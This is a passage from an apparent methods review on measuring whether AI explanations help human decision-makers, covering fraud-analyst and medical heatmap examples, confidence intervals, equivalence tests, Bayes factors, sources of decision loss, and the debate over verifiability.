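| Purchase and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 2.2% | 51 s | 38 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 3.2% | 67 s | 48 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 2.8% | 66 s | 49 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 2.6% | 58 s | 42 s |
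| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 1.2% | 56 s | 49 s |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 1.6% | 62 s | 53 s |

The three real explanation methods included TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. None of the three significantly changed dollar regret, accuracy or the escalation rate compared with the score alone, though regret was slightly higher with all of them. The placebos gave similar results, so there was no sign that the content of the real explanations improved decisions.

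The explanations made the analysts more confident. They gave the top confidence rating to 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, the condition with the highest dollar regret. They also rated the available information more highly with explanations. With the placebos, confidence was about the same as with the score alone, and the analysts rated the information lower than when they had only the purchase details, even though they still had those details and the score. Unlike Lukassen and colleagues' language models, the analysts evidently noticed whether an explanation made sense, but noticing did not change how well they decided.

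Neither study found that explanations significantly improved accuracy over the score alone, so the two disagree less about explanations than their conclusions suggest. They disagree more about the score itself, which reduced accuracy by 11 percentage points in the first study and raised it by almost 6 in the second. Both changes were statistically significant at the 10% level the researchers used. Amarasinghe and colleagues point to the different fraud rates as a likely reason, but they also changed the sample size and the available actions, so we can't tell from the comparison which change mattered.

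### How strong the second study's evidence is

Three analysts are too few to randomly assign to conditions, so Amarasinghe and colleagues randomly assigned purchases instead. They adjusted for average differences between the analysts, but that can't show how other analysts would respond. This limitation matters less for this retailer because these were all the analysts available for the job.

The conditions again came in a fixed order: the purchase alone, then the score, then the explanation methods starting with TreeSHAP, and finally the placebos. Any effect of practice or fatigue therefore cannot be separated from the effect of the display. The analysts also got no feedback on their decisions during the experiment, whereas in their normal work they regularly learned which ones had been wrong. They might have learned to use the explanations better if they had seen when they were misled by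 them.

In this experiment, which Martin and colleagues imitated with simulated users, the purchases also differed between conditions, and the batches were not equally difficult. A rotated design would have avoided much of this problem. With three batches, the first analyst could review batch A with the score alone, batch B with an explanation and batch C with a placebo, while the other two analysts reviewed the same batches with the conditions rotated. Every batch and every analyst would then appear in every condition.

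Another weakness is that the researchers set the dollar values used for scoring after the experiment, partly by consulting the analysts, so the analysts could not have known exactly how they would be scored. In interviews, the analysts said they had tried to be fast and precise, and that in practice managers tell them what to prioritise for each client and season. In a longer 2022 version of the paper, the researchers report recalculating dollar regret with many other cost values. No combination produced a significant difference between conditions, so the null result doesn't depend on the exact values.

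The study did find that explanations slowed the analysts down. TreeSHAP added 16 seconds per decision (p = 0.01) and TreeInterpreter added 14 (p = 0.03), and both differences remained after adjusting for the analyst and the value of the purchase. LIME added 6 seconds, which was not statistically significant. Practice usually makes people faster, so the fixed order probably reduced the measured slowdown, though fatigue could have increased it.

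With TreeSHAP, the analysts escalated one more purchase in every hundred, and the ten-minute penalty for each escalation accounts for about 6 of the 16 extra seconds. The other 10 seconds are time the analysts actually spent. The penalty accounts for a larger share of the time that the score saved, about 22 of 28 seconds, because the analysts escalated fewer purchases with it.

Removing the penalty also changes the comparison with the placebos. Without it, the times for TreeSHAP and random features are almost equal, at 48 and 49 seconds. With the penalty included, TreeSHAP took longer, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suggested that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the end. But the analysts apparently spent just as long on the random features and escalated fewer purchases. Extra material on the screen seems to have taken time whether or not it was relevant.

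The delay might be shorter in everyday use. One analyst carefully checked the explanations against the data and expected to get faster after learning to trust them. Another said that ignoring explanations that didn't make sense saved time. The researchers suspect that the analysts did some of this checking only because they were in an experiment.

The null result for dollar regret is weaker evidence. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, and those cases dominate the metric. Even if every purchase had cost $100, the 90% confidence interval for the difference between two conditions would have extended about two percentage points either way. Real prices vary, which makes the interval wider. The retailer has fairly good evidence that these explanations took up its analysts' time, but the experiment could easily have missed a one-percentage-point reduction in regret. A reduction of that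 size would be more than a tenth of the money lost to the analysts' errors.

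## Analysing a non-significant difference

Comparisons between people with and without an explanation often give a p-value above 0.05. An early example is *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020). On census data, participants who saw an AI's predictions did better than participants working alone, but adding explanations made no significant difference (p = 0.28). The study concluded that AI with explanations "did not substantially improve" accuracy over AI alone, which may be true, but the p-value doesn't establish it.

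### What a p-value above 0.05 means

A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect and every other assumption of the analysis held (Patra and Jha, 2026, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*). With p = 0.28, about 28 of every 100 such studies would show a gap at least this large even if explanations did nothing. The result is therefore compatible with explanations having no effect, but it might be just as compatible with their raising accuracy by several percentage points.

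A null result is informative if the study was precise enough to rule out any effect worth having. If the study could easily have missed such an effect, the result is inconclusive, even though its p-value can be the same as that of an informative result.

Researchers often mistake a non-significant difference for evidence of no difference. Oxford University's physiology department (DPAG) reports that about half of research papers and conference presentations treat p > 0.05 as proof of no effect. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* (2024) re-examined 135 claims of no effect from leading economics journals. Between 36% and 63% of the estimates behind those claims failed lenient tests of whether the effect was close to zero.

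In *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine*, Hoekstra, Monden and colleagues (2018) reanalysed 43 null results from one year of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On average, the results provided strong evidence that the treatment had no effect, but the strength of the evidence varied. The p-value did not reliably predict that strength, and sample size was a better predictor.

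### The interval around a difference

Suppose researchers test the heatmap from the medical example. They split 400 doctors into two equal groups and ask each doctor to diagnose 20 patients. The control group sees the scan and the model's prediction, and is right 74% of the time. The other group also sees the heatmap and is right 76% of the time, so the measured gain is 0.02.

The standard error indicates how much that gain would vary by chance if the researchers repeated the study. Because decisions by the same doctor are correlated (the intraclass correlation is 0.05 here), the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times what 4,000 independent decisions per group would give:

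SE = √[1.95 × (0.74 × 0.26 + 0.76 × 0.24) / 4,000] ≈ 0.0135.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from −0.007 to 0.047. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The interval in this study includes zero, and the p-value is 0.14. The heatmap might do slight harm, or it might prevent almost five wrong diagnoses per 100 patients.

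The interval still excludes gains above 0.047, about half the complementary value of 0.09 in this example. It also excludes 0.06, the gain doctors would have achieved with the best possible use of the heatmap, so these doctors left some of its information unused. In a real study, the complementary value would itself be an estimate from a pilot, which would make these comparisons less exact.

Other null results are much more precise, such as the interval of zero to two percentage points for highlighting words in book reviews.

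### Counting people instead of decisions

An analysis that treated the 8,000 diagnoses as independent would give a standard error of 0.0097. The 95% interval would run from 0.001 to 0.039, with p = 0.04, and the researchers would conclude that the heatmap works. If the heatmap had no effect, this analysis would still find a significant difference in about 16% of studies instead of 5%. It also makes null results look too precise, so a small study seems to rule out gains that it can't rule out.

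When everyone makes the same number of decisions, a simple way to account for the correlation between each person's answers is to calculate one score per person and compare the averages. Researchers can also estimate the uncertainty by drawing whole participants at random, with replacement, and recalculating the result each time. This keeps each person's answers together, so the resulting interval accounts for the correlation between them. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations, did this 10,000 times for one of its analyses.

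Recruiting more doctors improves precision more than asking each doctor for more diagnoses. Even if each of the 400 doctors judged thousands of patients, the standard error would still be about 0.0097, because the result would depend on which doctors happened to be in each group. Recruiting 800 doctors to make 20 diagnoses each would achieve the same precision.

### Power and the minimum detectable effect

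Power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference if the true effect has a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect for which the study has a chosen power, usually 80%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, calculates it as 2.8 standard errors. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold for 80% of estimates to be significant.

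For the heatmap study, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.0135, or about 0.038. If the true gain were 0.03, the study would detect it only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 320 doctors per group.

These calculations are most useful for planning. Once the results are in, the confidence interval better shows which effects the study has excluded. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), on AI agents whose tools fail silently, gives minimum detectable effects of 17 to 19 percentage points for three null comparisons, and warns against reading them as evidence of equivalence. But the 95% interval for the comparison with the 19-point figure runs from −2.6 to 7.9 points, which excludes gains above 7.9 points.

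### Testing whether an effect is too small to matter

No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, because the estimate always has some uncertainty. But researchers can show that the effect is smaller than the smallest improvement that would matter in practice, called the smallest effect of interest. They have to set this threshold before seeing the data. Suppose the hospital in the example sets it at 0.03.

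The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, which *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* explains in detail:

1. Test whether the data rule out a gain of 0.03 or more.
2. Test whether the data rule out a loss of 0.03 or more.
3. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, conclude that any effect is smaller than 0.03 in either direction.

This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate, lies entirely between −0.03 and 0.03. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error rate at one end of the interval.

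In the heatmap study, the 90% interval runs from −0.002 to 0.042. The data rule out neither zero nor a gain of 0.03, so the result is inconclusive. If the two groups had been equally accurate, with the same standard error, the interval would have run from −0.022 to 0.022 and established equivalence. *Equivalence tests* describes five possible combinations of an ordinary significance test and an equivalence test. In the heatmap study they would look like this:

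| Observed gain | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.038 to 0.082 | Yes | The heatmap helps enough to matter |
| 0.04 | 0.018 to 0.062 | Yes | It helps, but perhaps not enough |
| 0.02 | −0.002 to 0.042 | No | Inconclusive |
| 0 | −0.022 to 0.022 | No | Any effect is too small to matter |
| 0.015, with 2,000 doctors per group | 0.008 to 0.022 | Yes | It helps, but too little to matter |

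A study can easily be too small to establish equivalence. Even if the heatmap had no effect, 200 doctors per group would give only a 43% chance of passing both tests. An 80% chance would require about 350 doctors per group, and more if the true effect were small but not zero. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* therefore advises researchers to plan for both the presence and absence of an effect.

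A hospital that is only deciding whether to buy the heatmap can skip the second test. It would reject a useless heatmap as well as a harmful one, so it only needs to rule out a gain of 0.03 or more.

### Choosing the smallest effect of interest from costs

An explanation is worth using if the errors it prevents cost more than the explanation does. If it costs c per decision and each extra correct decision is worth v, the break-even gain in accuracy is c / v. Suppose a doctor whose time costs $2 a minute spends a minute and a half reading the heatmap, and avoiding a wrong diagnosis is worth $100. The heatmap then has to prevent at least 3 / 100 = 0.03 wrong diagnoses per patient. If decisions are scored in dollars, the smallest effect of interest is the explanation's cost per decision.

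If the heatmap took six minutes to read, the break-even gain would be 0.12, which is more than the 0.09 attainable, so the hospital could reject the heatmap without an experiment. If instead a wrong diagnosis cost $1,000, the break-even gain would be 0.003. Detecting a gain that small would take about 100 times as many doctors as detecting 0.03, or roughly 32,000 per group. When explanations are quick to read and errors are expensive, an experiment of realistic size may be unable to rule out a worthwhile gain.

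Many researchers use a conventional effect size instead. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a test of conversational help with AI explanations, used a sample of about 53 people per group to have 80% power to detect a "medium" effect, which for two groups means a difference of half a standard deviation. In the heatmap study, doctors' individual scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.135, so a medium effect would be a gain of almost 0.07. That is three quarters of the total possible gain, and more than the heatmap could provide even if doctors used it perfectly.

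The choice of margin can determine whether a result passes an equivalence test. With a margin of 0.05 instead of 0.03, the heatmap result would pass on the same data. The margin also mattered in a real study, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), which measured how much the influence of an explanation on job seekers' choices changed as the hiring AI's error rate rose from 10% to 30%. The change was 0.010, with a 90% interval from −0.011 to just over 0.030. This result met the preregistered margin of ±0.05 but narrowly missed a stricter one of ±0.03.

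If researchers set no margin beforehand, they can report the smallest one the data would support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), on language models' reports about their own computation, does this so that its conclusion doesn't depend on a threshold the researchers picked. For the heatmap, this margin is 0.02 + 1.645 × 0.0135, or about 0.042. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calls such margins exclusion bounds and does not declare equivalence from them. Readers can then compare the bound with their own costs.

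### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how probable the observed data are under two hypotheses. Unlike a p-value, it can provide evidence for no effect. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compares an effect of exactly zero with an effect drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. It treats Bayes factors between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive, above 3 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong evidence.

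Researchers must choose the standard deviation τ of that distribution, which represents how large they expect effects to be. For an observed difference d, the Bayes factor in favour of an effect is

√[SE² / (SE² + τ²)] × exp[(d² / 2SE²) × τ² / (SE² + τ²)].

With τ = 0.03, the heatmap data give a Bayes factor of 1.0, so they are equally probable with and without an effect. With τ = 0.09, they are 2.3 times as probable without an effect, because the larger τ puts more weight on large gains, which did not occur. Both results are inconclusive. Because the Bayes factor depends on τ, researchers should justify their choice of τ and report how much the result changes with it.

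Bayes factors and equivalence tests can disagree because they test different claims. If the two groups had been equally accurate, the equivalence test would have succeeded, but with τ = 0.03 the Bayes factor would have favoured no effect by only 2.4 to 1, because an effect of exactly zero is hard to tell apart from a very small one. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) therefore recommends equivalence tests and intervals for showing the absence of a meaningful effect, and Bayes factors or likelihood ratios for showing the absence of any effect. Someone deciding whether to use an explanation usually needs to know whether it has a meaningful effect.

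### A null result in one analysis and a significant one in another

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge whether a language model had answered difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems correctly. The problems came from an Indian engineering entrance exam, so most participants could not check the answers themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four of which were right, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

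The researchers planned for 25 people in each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it.

| What participants saw | Correct judgements | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
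| Answer only | 53.1% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| With reasoning trace | 60.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| With summary of trace | 57.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| With argument for | 58.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| With arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with two-sided arguments than with the answer alone, but the 95% interval ran from −2.6 to 17.0, so this is an inconclusive null result. The researchers also fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression, which models the odds of a correct judgement and gives each participant and each problem its own baseline. The odds with the answer alone were 0.72 times the odds with two-sided arguments (95% interval 0.53 to 0.97), a significant difference (p = 0.032).

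A mixed-effects model can be more sensitive than a raw comparison if it removes the noise that arises because some problems are harder than others. It should also account for differences between participants, but doing so normally widens the interval in this design because each person was in only one group.

Neither adjustment explains the result. The model's odds ratio of 0.72 is almost the same as the 0.74 from the raw percentages, but its standard error is much smaller than a simple calculation gives. The published interval implies a standard error of about 0.154 on the log odds scale. The percentages imply 192 answers in each of these two groups, and treating them all as independent gives a standard error of 0.207.

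The reported standard error of 0.154 is smaller than such a model can produce from this many answers. A group of n answers adds at least 4/n to the variance of the difference in log odds, because p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4. Two groups of 192 therefore give a standard error of at least √(8/192) = 0.204, whatever baselines the model includes. A standard error of 0.154 would require roughly 350 answers per group.

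The significant result therefore most likely comes from a mistake in how the analysis calculated its uncertainty. With a standard error of 0.207, the model's own odds ratio would have a p-value of about 0.11.

Even the raw interval is probably too narrow, because its calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. If the intraclass correlation were 0.05, as in the heatmap study, the interval would run from about −4 to 19 points, and the minimum detectable effect would be about 16 points. Two-sided arguments may well help, but a study of this size could detect only a very large benefit.

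The other results don't show that two-sided arguments work best either, since people who saw the reasoning trace were just as accurate overall as those who saw two-sided arguments. The main appeal of two-sided arguments is that people accepted fewer wrong answers with them than with the answer alone, but that difference was not significant even in the mixed-effects model (p = 0.156).

### Several outcomes, and plans made in advance

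Palod and colleagues' regressions contain 15 comparisons, covering accuracy, acceptance of right and wrong answers, and helpfulness ratings. Five have p-values below 0.05. If none of the 15 effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. The tests overlap, so this figure is only a rough guide.

The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false positive below 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. With 15 tests, the threshold is 0.05 / 15 = 0.0033, and only two differences remain significant, both in how helpful people found the explanations. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings, and would keep one more difference in helpfulness ratings. None of the results about people's judgements remains significant under either method.

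Researchers studying explanations can measure many outcomes, including accuracy, over-reliance, time, confidence and trust, each for several displays and kinds of user. When the main comparison shows no significant difference, one of the others often does. The usual protection is preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting data. For the heatmap study, the plan would name accuracy as the main outcome and 0.03 as the smallest effect of interest. It would also fix the number of doctors, the rules for excluding anyone, and the method of handling repeated decisions by the same doctor. The researchers could still report other results, labelled as exploratory.

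Plans of this kind appear to make published null results more common. Patra and Jha cite a comparison of psychology articles in which 96% of ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of Registered Reports, which journals accept based on the plan, before anyone knows the results. The comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from less selective publication and how much from fewer false positives, and the two kinds of paper may also test different hypotheses.

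The plan should also fix when data collection stops. After an inconclusive result like the heatmap's p = 0.14, researchers may recruit more doctors. If they test again after each new batch and stop at the first p below 0.05, they will get too many false positives. In a simulation by Patra and Jha with 100 such tests, 37.6% of studies gave a false positive. Researchers who want to test early can plan for it with stricter thresholds. In one standard design, they test once halfway through and stop if p is below about 0.005. Otherwise, they require p below about 0.048 at the end. This keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

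## Finding out why an explanation did not help

Suppose a trial of the medical heatmap was large enough to rule out any worthwhile gain, and a pilot had already shown that doctors were missing information the heatmap could supply. Then the cause must be what the doctors did with it. They may have ignored it, misread it, drawn the wrong conclusion from it, or made new mistakes because of it. The average score can't distinguish these causes, so researchers need other measurements.

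### Four places where people lose performance

Hullman and colleagues divide a decision into four steps. A person starts with a belief about how common each state is, takes in the signal, revises the belief and picks an action. At each step the person can fall behind the ideal decision-maker:

- Prior loss comes from starting with the wrong base rate.
- Receiver loss comes from failing to extract the information in the signal, perhaps because the person can't see it clearly or doesn't know how to read it.
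- Updating loss comes from revising the belief by more or less than the rules of probability require.
- Optimization loss comes from choosing an action that isn't the best one given the person's own belief. It includes lapses due to tiredness and slips in recording an answer.

Misunderstanding the task can add to all four.

In the medical example, the heatmap could improve the diagnosis of the 20 patients whom the doctors called ill even though the heatmap marked the lungs. Only 7 of them were ill, so a doctor who used the heatmap well would put the chance of illness at 35% and change the diagnosis to "well". The doctors in the table below all keep the diagnosis "ill" for these patients, each for a different reason, and all get 74 of the 100 diagnoses right.

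| Problem | What the doctor does | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prior | Thinks 60% of patients are ill, not 40%, and so arrives at 55% | Ask for the base rate before the first case |
| Information not extracted | Doesn't notice what the heatmap marks, and stays at 64% | Ask what it marked, and record whether the doctor opened it |
| Faulty updating | Notices, but lowers the estimate only from 64% to 55% | Compare the reported probability with the one that follows from the doctor's own prior |
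| Poor choice of action | Correctly estimates 35%, but diagnoses illness anyway | Ask for both a probability and a diagnosis, and check that they match |
| Misunderstood task | Correctly estimates 35%, but thinks a missed illness costs more points than a false alarm | Ask about the scoring before the first case |

The last two doctors give identical answers, and only the question about scoring distinguishes them. Hullman and colleagues therefore treat any test for a particular kind of loss as also testing whether participants understood the task. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) checked participants' understanding with up to five questions about the instructions and removed the 21 of 439 recruits who got the same question wrong three times.

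If doctors report probabilities, researchers can also calculate R(A), the best score attainable from those reports, to check whether the reports contain the heatmap's information. For the doctor who never noticed what the heatmap marked, R(A) is 0.74, because the reports contain none of that information. For the doctors who had the wrong prior or revised too timidly, R(A) is 0.80. Their reports still separate the 20 patients from the others, so these doctors took in the information but misused it.

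Taking these measurements can change how participants behave. A doctor who has to say what the heatmap marked will look at it more carefully next time. Researchers can limit this by asking only a random subset of participants, or by asking only at the end. Hullman and colleagues regard estimating each loss without bias as an open research problem.

### Explanations that people don't read

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to study how the design of explanations affects trust. They changed their focus when they found that participants often barely looked at the explanations.

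Online participants saw records of 15 Portuguese university students, including grades and tuition debts, and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice alone, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some participants saw only the AI's suggestion, while others also saw feature attributions as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text. The analysis covered 283 people, with 63 to 74 in each group.

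In the second round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the option that was plainly wrong. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow the instruction. Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

The 87% figure probably overstates the problem. The researchers put the instruction in the easiest case, where every participant's first choice was correct and the AI agreed with it, so participants had little reason to read on. Across the whole study, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Some may also have read the instruction but refused to give an answer they knew was wrong.

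Reading time is a poor substitute for an attention check. Participants took 1.9 times as long with highlighting as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart and 4.0 times as long with the text, but text takes longer to read. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds. People presumably lingered over the hard cases, so this difference doesn't show that reading did harm.

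To learn how reading an explanation affects decisions, researchers have to assign the reading at random. They could require a randomly chosen half of the participants to answer a question about the explanation before making their final choice. If that group makes better decisions than the other half, inattention was at least part of the reason the explanation did not help.

Accuracy in the student task rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it, about what participants would have scored by always copying the AI. When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. Both figures include participants who saw no explanation, so they don't show that explanations helped anyone tell good suggestions from bad ones.

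Another way to measure attention is to hide the explanation behind a button and count who clicks. Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. One group of 91 got no recommendation, but could click to see the AI's evidence for and against a high income. In that group, 57 people (63%) opened the evidence in every round. This is an upper limit on how many read it every time, since people can open something and ignore it.

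A separate group saw the same evidence without having to click. They took about 15 seconds longer per case than people who saw only the AI's recommendation, so they evidently spent some time on the evidence. Their average Brier penalty was 0.185, compared with 0.173 for the recommendation alone and 0.230 for the group with buttons. None of the differences between groups was significant. Having only four cases per person makes the comparison imprecise, but there is no sign that showing people the evidence was enough to help.

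### Gains and losses that cancel out

An explanation can change many decisions and leave the average where it was. Suppose the model in the medical example is right about 80 of the 100 patients, and the heatmap makes doctors follow it more often:

| | Model right (80 patients) | Model wrong (20 patients) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctors follow the model** | | | |
| Without heatmap | 68 | 14 | 82 |
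| With heatmap | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| **Doctors are correct** | | | |
| Without heatmap | 68 | 6 | 74 |
| With heatmap | 72 | 2 | 74 |

With the heatmap, doctors make four more correct diagnoses when the model is right and four fewer when it is wrong. A study that reported only overall accuracy would find no effect, although doctors miss 18 of the model's 20 errors with the heatmap and 14 without it.

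Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found signs of this pattern. They recruited 320 people online. Half predicted whether a person's income was above a threshold, and half whether a pupil would pass a course. Everyone saw predictions from the language model GPT-4o, which were right about 70% of the time. In each half, a quarter of the participants saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanation appeared word by word, and participants could answer only once it was complete, so they were less likely to skip it.

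Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays (p = 0.44), but the rate at which people followed the AI did (p = 0.03). People followed it significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The most extreme style seemed to have less effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. In an exploratory analysis, people followed wrong predictions more often when they saw explanations, and the increase was at least as large as for right predictions.

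Equal increases don't cancel when the model is usually right. In a yes/no task, let q be the share of cases the model gets right, g the rise in how often people follow its right predictions and h the rise for its wrong ones. Accuracy then changes by

qg − (1 − q)h.

If a model is right 70% of the time, and an explanation made people agree with it 5 percentage points more often on both its right and its wrong predictions, their accuracy would rise by 2 points. For accuracy to stay the same, agreement would have to rise 2.3 times as much on wrong predictions as on right ones. Marusich and colleagues had 80 people per display make 20 decisions each, so the 95% interval around a difference in accuracy would extend at least 3 points either side. Their result could mean that the gains and losses cancelled completely, or that there was a small gain the study could not detect.

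An unchanged average can also mean that hardly any answers changed. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 students puzzles in which they picked the missing panel of a visual pattern. Students answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0%, 49.8% and 48.8%. In the 206 cases where a student had first disagreed with the AI, accuracy after the explanation stayed at 33.7% when the AI was wrong and fell from 64.8% to 62.0% when the AI was right. Confidence, on a five-point scale, rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation. Students apparently noticed the explanations, but mostly became surer of the answers they had already chosen. With so few students, the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

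Following a wrong prediction can be reasonable. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person should follow the AI, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to judge reliance by whether people defer when the AI is more likely than they are to be right. By that standard, a rise in over-reliance is a reason to ask whether people could have spotted the errors, which depends on what the explanation let them check.

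### Whether explanations must let people check the answer

A person and an AI achieve complementary performance when they do better together than either does alone. Fok and Weld's main argument is that an explanation contributes to this only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer.

Their central example is a maze. The AI says whether there is a way through, and explains a "yes" by highlighting a route. Finding a route can take a long search, but anyone can quickly trace a highlighted one and see whether it crosses a wall. People can accept the answers that pass this check and spend their effort on the rest. A failed check doesn't prove that the "yes" was wrong, because the maze may have another route.

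Most explanations offer no such check. Highlighted words in a film review may seem to support a positive rating even though the reviewer went on to call the film terrible. If the highlighted words look irrelevant, the AI's answer may still be right, so the reader has to judge the review from scratch.

In support, Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from published experiments. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five tasks, and in all five, people working with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so when shown only the AI's prediction and confidence. The agreement is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published, and some of their classifications are debatable. For example, they counted written rationales as allowing verification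 for trivia questions but not for logic questions.

Guo and colleagues reply that verifiability amounts to independent value, and that an explanation can help without it. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, for example, telling people the model's accuracy improved their decisions even though it gave them no information about any particular review.

This disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Participants who saw that statement did better than the prediction-only control but still worse than the model alone. Fok and Weld therefore count the experiment as a failure to achieve complementary performance, while Guo and colleagues count the gain over the control as a success.

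Guo and colleagues' translation of verifiability also seems too narrow. Fok and Weld's best example of a verifiable explanation is a route drawn through a maze. The route has little value on its own, because on blank paper it gives the reader almost no information beyond the AI's "yes". It becomes useful when the reader can also see the walls, because it makes information in the maze easier to extract. Decision theory can account for this kind of help, so the remaining dispute is whether verification is the only way to achieve complementary performance.

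Researchers could refute Fok and Weld by finding an explanation that doesn't let people check individual answers but still helps them score higher than the AI alone, people alone, and people shown only the AI's prediction. Another kind of experiment would vary how easily people can check the answer. Fok and Weld suggest asking which of three exits from a maze is nearest. They predict that showing the shortest route to the AI's chosen exit won't produce complementary performance, because another exit might be nearer, but that showing the shortest routes to all three will. Researchers could also calculate the independent value of each display. If two displays had the same independent value but only the checkable one helped, verifiability would matter in a way that independent value doesn't capture.

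In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Clickable sources, which people could use to check the answer, made them follow right answers more often and wrong ones less often. This supports Fok and Weld. People also followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, which exposes a fault without showing the right answer. That finding is less secure because the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, and they occurred naturally in only 3 of the 12 explanations of wrong answers.

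Cohen and colleagues also tested 80 students on ten logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on six.

| What students saw | Accuracy | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With AI-written explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| With expert-written explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |

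The AI-written explanations helped on both kinds of question, so the effects did not cancel out. Accuracy also exceeded the AI's own 60%, but the study can't establish complementary performance because it had no group working unaided. The result fits Fok and Weld's thesis, since a reader can check a logical argument step by step. But readers could presumably check the experts' arguments too, and those helped much less. Either the AI's arguments were easier to check or something else about them helped. The experiment had only 20 students per display and four AI errors, which is too little data to tell which.

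### Differences between novices and experts

An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. If an explanation raises novices' accuracy by 6 points and lowers experts' by 6, a study with equal numbers of each will find no average effect. This is plausible, since an explanation may teach novices something experts already know and distract the experts from better evidence.

Palod and colleagues looked for such differences in their experiment on exam problems. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said how familiar each problem was. The table compares people who saw only the answer with those who also saw arguments for and against it:

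| Familiarity with the problem | Answer only | With arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Know the answer | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 64.0% |
| Can't solve it | 46.7% | 56.7% |

Two-sided arguments seem to help people who are unsure, but the evidence that they harm people who know the answer is weak. Those who knew the answer were right 61.5% of the time with two-sided arguments and 80.0% without them. The published percentages imply that the first figure comes from just 13 judgements, 8 of them correct, and the second from about 35. Even if all the judgements were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from a loss of 48 points to a gain of 11.

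Spillner and colleagues compared people with and without prior experience of AI. Among those without it, text explanations led 77% to switch to the AI's answer when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. Among those with experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. The experienced group appears both more sceptical and more discerning. However, experience with AI isn't expertise in student careers, and the researchers split the results this way only after seeing the data. In their statistical model of switching, experience weakened the effect of text, but this was the only significant interaction they reported. If the model included every pair of factors, they tested 18 interactions, and about one would be significant by chance.

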